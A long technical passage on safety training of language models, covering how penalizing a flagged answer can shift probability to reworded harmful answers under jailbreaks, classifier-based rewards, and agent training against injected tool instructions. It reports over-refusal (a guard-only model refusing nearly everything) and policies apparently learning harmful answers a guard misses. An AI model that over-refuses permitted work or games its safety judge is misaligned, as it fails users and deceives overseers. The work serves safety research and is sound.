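Suppose the model can give four answers to the poison request: the flagged recipe, the same recipe in other words, a curt refusal, and gibberish. The penalty depends only on the flagged recipe's probability, so if that falls to 0.1%, the penalty is the same whether the probability moves to the refusal, the reworded recipe or the gibberish.

The training step does favor some answers, because it raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. Here is one step of gradient ascent with a step size of 1, on a plain version of the request and on a jailbreak:

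| Answer | Plain request, before | After | Jailbreak, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged recipe | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Reworded recipe | 30% | 26% | 60% | 70% |
| Refusal | 60% | 70% | 30% | 26% |
| Gibberish | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Harmful in total | 35% | 27% | 65% | 71% |

The flagged recipe loses three quarters of its probability in both cases. On the jailbreak, however, the model becomes more likely to give a harmful answer, because the reworded recipe already had the highest probability.

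Although the step raised the logits of all three alternatives, two of them lost probability, since softmax depends on how a logit changes relative to the others. For a small step, an alternative gains only if

$$p_i\;>\;\sum_{j}p_j^2-p(1-p)$$

where the sum covers all the alternatives. In the example, the threshold is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so only the answer at 60% gains. The most likely alternative always gains. If the bad response has at least half the probability, no alternative loses. If the bad response is already rare, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the threshold is at its highest.

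### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland named this pattern the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), which studies how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions for others. They proved that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, lowering one class's probability always raises the probability of the most likely other class. When the predictions are concentrated on a few classes, most of the other classes lose probability, and the effect is stronger if the penalized class was already unlikely.

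They demonstrated this with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely and they pushed one down, the lost probability spread evenly over the others. When they pushed down the most likely class of a peaked distribution, the other likely classes gained. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about one in 100,000, the top class gained sharply and every other class fell, including some that had been fairly likely.

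To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both answers and replies to unrelated questions. Almost all of them became less likely, even the preferred answers. The missing probability went to the tokens the model already favored. The log-probability of the top token, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63, faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised that of the preferred answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after such training.

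DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, so these runs don't isolate the penalty. The displacement that Razin and colleagues found in paired training is a related effect. Rewordings of the rejected answer also became less likely, though more slowly than the answer itself. This is somewhat encouraging for safety, because it shows that a penalty on one recipe can lower the probability of similar ones in a real network. The toy model rules this out by giving each answer its own logit.

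Unlearning gives more direct evidence about what replaces a suppressed answer. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about one author's parents by repeating the word "always". After NPO, when asked which language another author wrote in, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The original answer was that she typically wrote in English to reach a global audience. The original wording's probability score had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the new answer still contained the fact. These are two selected examples, but they show how a test that checks only for the flagged wording can miss the same content in different words.

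#### A disputed remedy and a more reliable one

Ren and Sutherland proposed fixing this by training the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. In a test with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this extra training made the answers slightly worse before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, however, GPT-3.5 preferred them to the ordinary version's answers 69% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 60% of the time. Using this method to prohibit poison recipes would mean first teaching the model to write them, which would be dangerous if the later training didn't fully reverse it.

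Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested the fix on Pythia-410M and found that it hardly helped the preferred answers. Their own method weakens the push on a rejected answer once its average token probability drops below about 10%. The table gives the changes in log-probability during training, with those for rejected answers calculated from the reported margins:

| Training | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Unrelated answers |
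|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO after training on both answers | −12.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 |
| DPO with a weakened push | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Plain DPO made unrelated answers even less likely than the rejected ones. Weakening the push against rejected answers nearly stopped this damage, which supports the idea that most of the harm comes from continuing to push down answers that are already unlikely. The fading push in NPO and KTO should give similar protection. However, the weakened push made rejected answers only about 1,500 times less likely, compared with hundreds of billions of times under plain DPO. That is plenty for an answer that people merely like less, but it may not be enough for a harmful recipe that an attacker can make likely again.

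### When training on failures alone works

Research on mathematical reasoning shows that redistribution can also be helpful. The experiments in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. At each step, the model wrote eight answers per problem and a program checked them. One version learned only from the wrong answers and another only from the right ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in the stated number of attempts:

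| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, using PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Training on wrong answers alone improved single-attempt accuracy almost as much as PPO did. It also preserved the variety that helps a model solve hard problems when it gets many attempts, whereas training on right answers alone reduced that variety.

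The toy model suggests why this worked. The wrong answers came from the language model itself, so they were seldom extremely unlikely. On MATH, the model was already right 63% of the time, so the most likely alternative to a wrong answer was often a correct one. According to the paper's analysis, the push on a token with probability p is also proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero for words the model is nearly certain of. Training therefore does little damage to the ordinary grammar in a wrong answer, whereas unlikelihood training pushes hardest on those words. Updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

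Training on wrong answers alone helped at first, but performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. Adding the right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline. The experiments also used only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics.

Later papers are less optimistic. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that penalizing errors mostly strengthens the model's dominant line of reasoning and takes probability away from less likely but valid ones. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole sequences. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), penalizing unlikely tokens made the model's output less varied, as the squeezing effect predicts, but restricting those penalties made the output too random and caused training to collapse.

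On a successful jailbreak, unlike in these mathematics problems, the most likely alternative to a bad answer is often another bad one.

### Choosing a remedy

The jailbreak example shows how the main remedies differ. Each row of this table starts from the same probabilities and takes one step of size 1:

| Training signal | Flagged recipe | Reworded recipe | Refusal | Gibberish | Harmful in total |
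|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Penalty on the flagged recipe | 1% | 70% | 26% | 3% | 71% |
| The same penalty, plus a refusal to imitate | 1% | 40% | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| A refusal to imitate, without a penalty | 5% | 32% | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Penalty on sampled answers labeled harmful | 5% | 51% | 38% | 5% | 56% |

**An explicit refusal target** is the only one of these signals that specifies where the probability should go. Training on a written refusal raises its logit and lowers all the others. When this is combined with the penalty at equal weight, the net push is +1 for the refusal, −1 for the flagged recipe and zero for everything else. Training on the refusal alone reduced the total probability of harmful outputs even more, because the penalty also raises the logit of the reworded recipe. This fits the Singlish experiment, where most of the improvement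 came from imitating refusals. A penalty may work better on a real model than in this toy example, since it can also make similar recipes less likely. As in the Singlish experiment, the training data also needs helpful answers to harmless requests, to limit over-refusal.

**A KL term** prevents squeezing by keeping the other answers in their old proportions. In the version that Abdolmaleki and colleagues derived, perfect optimization would remove the flagged recipe and divide each remaining probability by 0.95. The refusal would rise to 32% and the reworded recipe to 63%. The harmful total would barely fall, because the KL term also preserves harmful answers that nobody flagged.

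**Retain data** protects the model's behavior on other prompts, so it has no effect in the toy model, which has only one prompt. It works best with a loss whose gradient shrinks as the output becomes less likely. Li and colleagues report that gradient ascent tends to outweigh the retain loss, so the model still deteriorates. Like the KL term, retain data doesn't stop the model from rewording the recipe.

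Some methods protect fluency by limiting how far the probability of a bad answer can fall. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds a loss on tokens in rejected answers. With the paper's settings, this loss starts to grow quickly once a token's probability falls below about 29%. That makes sense when a rejected answer is mostly good, but when the answer is forbidden, it hinders the suppression that the label is meant to produce.

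**Sampling bad examples from the current model** addresses rewording. If the reworded recipe becomes the model's most likely answer, it will soon appear among the samples, and a reviewer or classifier can label it. In the last row of the table, the penalty applies to each harmful answer as often as the model produces it, so the reworded recipe loses the most probability. The flagged wording barely changes because the model rarely produces it, and gibberish gains slightly because it isn't harmful.

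Li and colleagues use a similar idea for unlearning, adding the model's own most confident outputs to the material it is trained to forget. Using this method for safety without labeling the outputs as good or bad would suppress refusals, because a refusal is the model's most confident output on a plain harmful request.

Reweighting stored examples can make training on them resemble training on fresh samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) multiplies the push on each stored bad answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was collected, up to a maximum of 1. An answer that has become 1,000 times less likely then gets a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.67 under NPO. This avoids pushing down answers the model no longer gives, but unlike fresh sampling, it cannot reveal new wordings of bad answers.

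Training on fresh samples also suppresses a bad response more slowly as the response becomes rarer. A response with probability p makes up only a fraction p of the samples, so even applying gradient ascent to every occurrence lowers its probability roughly as 1/t, as unlikelihood does. When one answer in 100,000 is a violation, a trainer needs about 100,000 samples to find one. Prompts written to provoke violations make them easier to find, but refusals must then be likely enough on those prompts to gain the probability that the harmful answers lose.

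## Using a safety classifier's verdict as the reward

When a safety classifier supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, it judges each answer the model writes during training, so a reworded version of a flagged answer gets its own verdict. The trainer has to choose a formula that turns verdicts into rewards, and this formula determines whether an answer can be helpful enough to offset the penalty for breaking a safety rule.

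### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the classifier gives each response a verdict or a score. A formula turns this into a reward, often by combining it with a separate helpfulness score. An update then makes responses with high rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for the last step, compares responses to the same prompt. A response with reward r_i gets an advantage of

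$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the rewards in the group. Training pushes each response's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the poison request. The classifier passes five, which get a reward of 1, and flags three, which get 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each passed answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each flagged one −1.29. A reward of −10 for flagged answers would give the same advantages, so normalization can remove the effect of a penalty's size. If the classifier passes or flags all eight, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

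### Safety scores in Sparrow and DeepSeek-R1

An early example is Sparrow, DeepMind's information-seeking chat model. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind broke good dialogue down into 23 rules and asked raters about each one separately. One rule forbids threats, and another forbids hateful or insulting comments.

People talked with Sparrow either naturally or while trying to make it break a rule. DeepMind (2022) used their choices between responses to train a preference model, and their rule-breaking attempts to train a rule model, which predicts whether a response violates a given rule. Reinforcement learning then used both models' scores as rewards. After this training, Sparrow still broke the rules 8% of the time when people tried to make it do so.

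*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes a similar division. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model pointwise, on individual model-written responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear difference in quality.

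Each general prompt belonged to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and responses to it were scored only with that dataset's reward. A harmful recipe written for a safety prompt therefore gets no reward for being useful. But this scoring also doesn't penalize a curt refusal of a safety prompt for being unhelpful, or a harmful answer to a helpfulness prompt for being harmful. The design works only if someone has put each prompt in the right dataset, which is hardest for requests that look innocent.

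DeepSeek added the general prompts and their learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. Longer training against the preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model's score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

### Two rewards for the same model

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares a reward based on safety alone with one that also counts helpfulness and refusals. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, which can reason before it answers ("thinking" mode) or answer directly. Their 4-billion-parameter guard model supplied the safety verdicts.

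The guard-only reward was 1 if the guard labeled both the reasoning and the answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward used a helpfulness score h from another model, WorldPM:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The minimum caps the reward for an unsafe answer at −10, so a helpfulness score of 4 becomes −10 and a score of −12 stays the same.

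The training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a dataset of plain and disguised harmful requests. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each, and the team discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, which also removed the jailbreaks that had worked every time. This left 6,700 samples for direct answers and 13,700 for thinking mode.

The Qwen team didn't use its own guard to test the results, since the model might have learned to exploit that guard's errors. WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model judged safety instead, and WildGuard also counted refusals. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality:

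| Mode and reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by the larger Qwen model | Refusals | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
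| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

Training with the guard-only reward made the model refuse nearly everything, because a refusal always earned the full reward and was never a mistake on the training prompts.

The hybrid reward had little effect on most tests of ability. The largest loss was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy in thinking mode fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The guard-only model scored 53.1% on the same test.

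#### What the refusal rate measures

The refusal rates in the table cover harmful and harmless prompts together, so they don't measure over-refusal. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. A model that refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one would have a refusal rate of about 90%.

If the reported rate covers the whole set, the guard-only model refused about 2,135 of the 2,210 prompts when answering directly. Only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%, which is severe over-refusal. The hybrid model refused about 117 prompts, but we can't tell from the total how many were harmless. The fall from 12.9% to 5.3% may mostly reflect a change in how the model handles harmful requests.

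The hybrid model's answers to those harmful prompts did change. WildGuard classified at least 92% of them as safe and not refusals. The reward encouraged this by capping even justified refusals at −5, while a safe answer with other useful content kept its full helpfulness score.

Measuring over-refusal requires a separate count of refusals on harmless requests. *HIPO* (2026), which uses constrained reinforcement learning to train models to follow a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), includes such a count. Its safety prompt required the model to refuse help with wrongdoing but allowed harmless educational information. A model trained on written examples refused 28.1% of harmless queries, while the model trained with HIPO refused 8.6%. Fewer attacks also succeeded against the HIPO model.

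#### Why the two judges disagreed

With the hybrid reward, unsafe direct answers fell from 35.3% to 1.9% as measured by WildGuard, a reduction of 95%. As measured by the larger Qwen model, they fell from 52.5% to 13.5%, a reduction of 74%. The larger model was already stricter before training, which explains some of the gap between the final rates. But the proportional reduction was also smaller under the larger model, which would happen if the policy had learned to write answers that smaller guards pass but a more capable judge flags.

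The hybrid reward gives the policy an incentive to find harmful answers that the guard misses, because these keep their full helpfulness score, which can be far above the −5 for a refusal. Under the guard-only reward, a missed harmful answer and a refusal both get 1, so the policy gains nothing by finding the guard's mistakes. The two judges almost agreed on the guard-only model, but that model refuses nearly everything, so there was little for them to disagree about.

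### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI uses a different formula to discourage useless refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse, but their judgment could depend on the wording. For example, the reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

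Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from written examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays at a safe level of detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r=h\times s$$

where the safety score s runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Mild or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It counts direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative.

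Here are some invented scores for the poison request:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial recipe, a mild violation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useless refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe storage and first-aid advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The full recipe gets zero reward however helpful it is. The useless refusal also gets zero, so the reward does not distinguish between them. The partial recipe gets a much higher reward than the curt refusal, and only a safe answer that is quite helpful gets a higher one. In general, a violation gets a higher reward than a safe answer whenever its product h × s is higher than the safe answer's helpfulness.

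The quality of the safe alternatives therefore affects how strongly training suppresses even severe violations. Suppose a trainer combines this reward with a KL penalty at β = 0.1, and a jailbreak makes the reference model give the full recipe 90% of the time. If the other 10% of answers are curt refusals, the best policy still gives the recipe 77% of the time. If they give safe advice instead, that rate falls to 2.2%. With a reward of 1 for any safe answer and 0 for the recipe, the rate would fall to 0.04% in both cases. The earlier training on written examples matters because it teaches the model safe answers that can get a high reward.

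#### Results by intent and severity

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled one used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward.

They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use and sampled four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose). It also graded each answer's safety and rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4.

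In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones, where the model offered alternatives instead of only refusing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on every type of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

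In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model broke the policy slightly more often than the refusal-trained model in one category, malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues say these extra failures were probably less severe. The worked example would predict this pattern, because helpfulness makes some mild violations worthwhile, while severe ones earn no reward.

A separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated how harmful each unsafe answer was likely to be. In both comparisons, the safe-completion models' unsafe answers were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were rated as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

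Outside reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, using their own judgment of what was safe. They also chose the more helpful answer or declared a tie:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training reduced clearly unsafe answers by a third in the controlled comparison. Reviewers still rated about one in ten answers from both safe-completion models as unsafe or borderline unsafe. Some of these answers may have complied with OpenAI's policy, which the reviewers had not seen.

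OpenAI had also changed that policy. It used to forbid advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but the test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable under the new rule. The one exception based on the request is when a user states a clear intent to cause harm. The model should then refuse to give even general information that would otherwise be allowed, so the safety label on an answer can still depend on the prompt.

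### Rewarding the refusal itself

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the older goal of refusing harmful requests but used a much simpler reward. Each training prompt is labeled harmful or benign, and a program checks whether the answer is a refusal. The model gains a fixed reward for refusing a harmful prompt and loses the same amount for refusing a benign one. It must also write out its safety reasoning before the answer. It earns a small formatting reward for doing so, but the program does not judge the content of the reasoning.

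Answers to benign prompts can also earn a reward for helpfulness. A separate model scores all the answers in a group, and those above the group's average get a bonus. Those below average get neither a bonus nor a penalty. Helpfulness doesn't count toward the reward on harmful prompts, so it cannot compensate for a violation there.

The program detects refusals by searching for about 20 phrases, including "I apologize", "I cannot" and "I am not". An answer that says "I'm sorry" and then gives the poison recipe would earn the full bonus, and a letter of apology that the user asked for would count as an improper refusal. Safe advice that contains none of the phrases earns no bonus on a harmful prompt, even though it would get the highest reward in the safe-completion example.

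The training set contained about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 benign prompts, plus XSTest, and fewer than 200 training steps were enough for large gains. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on WildGuard's test set and under PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. The last column gives refusals of harmless questions from CoCoNot, a test of when models should decline:

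| Model | WildGuard attacks, before → after | PAIR attacks, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6 → 6.4 | 67.7 → 4.6 | 11.1 → 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0 → 2.4 | 10.8 → 0.6 | 11.1 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1 → 0.3 | 44.4 → 0.2 | 3.7 → 6.9 |

The attacks, including ones that were not in the training data, became much less successful on all three models. Over-refusal fell slightly on the two smaller models but nearly doubled on the larger one. Performance on math word problems rose by 4.4 and 2.9 points for the Qwen models and fell by 8.3 points for Llama.

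The safety test started with the same phrase check used in the reward, then applied Llama Guard. An answer that apologized and then gave harmful content could have passed in both training and testing. The near-zero attack rates therefore need to be checked with a judge that evaluates the whole answer.

When the team removed the helpfulness reward, the models lost general ability and became no safer. The team also tried the safety reward alone on a version of Qwen2.5-3B without instruction training. Early in training, the model became better at recognizing harmful requests, and its over-refusal kept falling as training went on. The guard-only reward in the Qwen experiment had the opposite effect, probably because it never penalized a refusal and its prompts were all harmful.

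### When helpfulness can buy a violation

The same four answers to the poison request get very different rewards under these designs. The table reuses the invented scores from the safe-completion example, ignores AlphaAlign's formatting reward and sets its refusal bonus to 1. It assumes that the Qwen guard flags both recipes:

| Reward | Safe advice | Curt refusal | Partial recipe | Full recipe |
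|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdict alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness plus safety | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Helpfulness times safety | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Qwen's hybrid | its helpfulness score | −5 or less | −10 or less | −10 or less |
| AlphaAlign | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the scores gives the weakest protection. The partial recipe beats the curt refusal, and the full recipe comes close to it. In this example, any safety weight above 1.8 makes the curt refusal beat both recipes. A large enough weight works because the helpfulness score cannot exceed 1, but the required weight grows as violations get milder. An answer with a safety score of 0.9 would need a weight above 9.

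Multiplication blocks the trade only for violations with a safety score of zero. A trainer could make the penalty stricter by raising the safety score to a power. The fourth power of 0.5 is about 0.06, which lowers the partial recipe's reward below the curt refusal's and leaves the rewards of fully safe answers unchanged. A trainer could also round every score below some threshold down to zero, which turns a graded score back into a good-or-bad label.

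Qwen caps the reward for a flagged answer at −10, however helpful the answer is. A refusal normally scores higher, but it can also fall below −10 if the helpfulness model scores it very low. Giving every refusal a fixed −5 would remove that exception. For this prompt, AlphaAlign and a reward based only on the safety verdict ignore helpfulness, so neither lets a flagged answer outscore a refusal by being more helpful.

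These comparisons assume that the classifier's verdicts are correct. If the classifier passes a violation, the hybrid and the product give it full credit for helpfulness, and a complete recipe will often be more helpful to the person asking than safe advice.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, and developers have to decide whether to judge it for safety too. Qwen's rewards penalize unsafe reasoning even when the answer is safe. DeepSeek scores the reasoning and the answer together for safety, but only the answer for helpfulness. The safe-completion reward bases both its safety and helpfulness scores on the final answer alone.

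In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward the model for harmful reasoning. They argue that a model which never considers a harmful reading of a prompt can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, so it refuses both. To see whether existing models consider harmful readings, they gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and used OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm, to rate the reasoning and the answers. The reasoning was mostly safe, and when it was harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

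They used the same API to compute the reward. On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning was its harm score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer was 1 minus its harm score. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness instead.

At first, Kim and Kumar added the two parts of the reward and applied the total to the whole response. Harmful reasoning then increased throughout training, well beyond any useful level, and spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Adding the parts also lets a higher reasoning score offset a more harmful answer. Reasoning with a score of 0.3 followed by an answer with a harm score of 0.3 earns 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, the same as a response with no harmful content.

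Applying each part's reward only to that part's tokens made training stable. Harmful reasoning could then no longer increase the answer's reward. Kim and Kumar report that the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of its size and was comparable to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method. It was also more robust to attacks that insert harmful text into the reasoning, because it had learned to recover from such text during training.

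This approach is suitable only if users can't read the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model works through several steps of a blackmail scheme before it refuses. Someone running the model on their own computer would see those steps, so the model would already have broken a rule against producing such instructions.

### Rewards for an agent's actions

An AI agent can do harm through actions such as deleting files or sending data, even if its final message is harmless. It takes these actions through tool calls, which are text in a fixed format that makes a program carry out an action. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters in a simulated environment, where tool calls had no real consequences.

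The correct behavior depended on the type of request:

- For a benign request, the agent had to make a valid tool call without asking for confirmation.
- A malicious request required a clear refusal and no tool call.
- A sensitive request, such as deleting files, required the agent to ask the user first and obey the answer. The simulation replied "yes" or "no" at random.
- If a tool returned hidden malicious instructions, the agent had to alert the user and wait for confirmation in the same way.

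Each check gave 1 or 0, and the reward was the product of these scores and two checks on the response's format. Failing any one check therefore reduced the whole reward to zero, so a response with a mild violation could not earn partial reward as it can under graded safety scores.

A program can detect a properly formatted tool call exactly, so this rule should be easier to enforce than one about the meaning of an answer. But when the reward for malicious requests only checked for tool calls, the model sometimes still tried to invoke a tool without the required markers. Sha and colleagues then also required approval from a classifier they trained to recognize refusals, which made the reward depend partly on a learned judge.

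They tested the agents on their own data and on public benchmarks. ASB tests risky requests from users, InjecAgent tests malicious instructions in tool outputs, and the two BFCL tests measure ordinary tool use. Higher scores are better except on InjecAgent:

| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own malicious requests | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Own sensitive requests | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
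| Own malicious tools | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 94.6 |
| ASB | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is better) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BFCL | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

The agents did almost perfectly on the team's own safety tests, which came largely from the same kind of generated data as the training set. The gains on ASB were much smaller. On the team's own test of ordinary tasks, scores rose from 56.0 to 92.5 for the smaller agent and from 75.0 to 94.6 for the larger one. But the larger agent lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live, so in its case these public tests don't support Sha and colleagues' conclusion that their training preserves usefulness.

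The 14-billion-parameter agent learned the rule narrowly when it trained only on threats from users. It scored 88.8 on ASB, but its InjecAgent score worsened from 12.4 to 51.4, meaning it had become far more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Adding tool threats to the training lowered the InjecAgent score to 3.0, but the ASB score fell to 43.5.

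## Checking whether the trained model keeps to the prohibition

A falling training loss shows only that the model has become less likely to repeat the flagged answers. To find out whether the model follows the rule, a tester has to sample its answers, first to requests like those in training and then under conditions that training didn't cover.

### Counting violations on new prompts

The tester first measures the model's violation rate on harmful requests that the developers kept out of training. The tester samples answers with the same settings users will have and, as in the Qwen3Guard experiment, labels them with a judge that was not used in training. The model fails this check if the judge finds violations, or if the violation rate is low only when the training classifier labels the answers.

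Suppose the sample contains no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples without a violation | Highest rate still allowed | Violations in a million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
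| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a test of 3,000 samples finds no violations, the model could still produce about 1,000 violations in a million requests of the same kind. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests resembles the test prompts, a million ordinary requests would produce about one violation at that rate. But someone who wants the poison recipe can send only harmful requests like those in the test, and would then get about one violation per 1,000 requests.

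The bound also holds only if the judge catches every violation. If the judge misses 42% of them, like the classifier in the earlier example, finding no violations in 3,000 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.17%. That classifier's false-alarm rate of 4% would also flag about 120 of 3,000 acceptable answers, so people need to read the flagged answers before counting them as violations.

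### Averages that hide failing prompts

Ten answers to each of 300 prompts make 3,000 samples, but they may not be independent. If some prompts always fail, the nine extra answers per prompt don't help estimate how common such prompts are. Finding no failures then shows only that no more than about 1% of prompts always fail.

An average violation rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt produces a violation once in a thousand attempts, or that one prompt in a thousand produces a violation every time. The second case is worse for a prohibition, because anyone who finds such a prompt can reliably get the prohibited output and share the prompt with others.

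Entesari and Fazlyab prove a related result in their work on chance-constrained fine-tuning. They measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of the safe answer on each example. Even if the average drop may not exceed μ, a share α of the examples can still have drops larger than τ, as long as ατ is less than μ. For example, suppose the limit on the average is 0.1. If the log-probability drops by 1.1 on 9% of the examples and doesn't change on the rest, the average drop is 0.099, which is within the limit. But on that 9%, the safe answer is only a third as likely as before.

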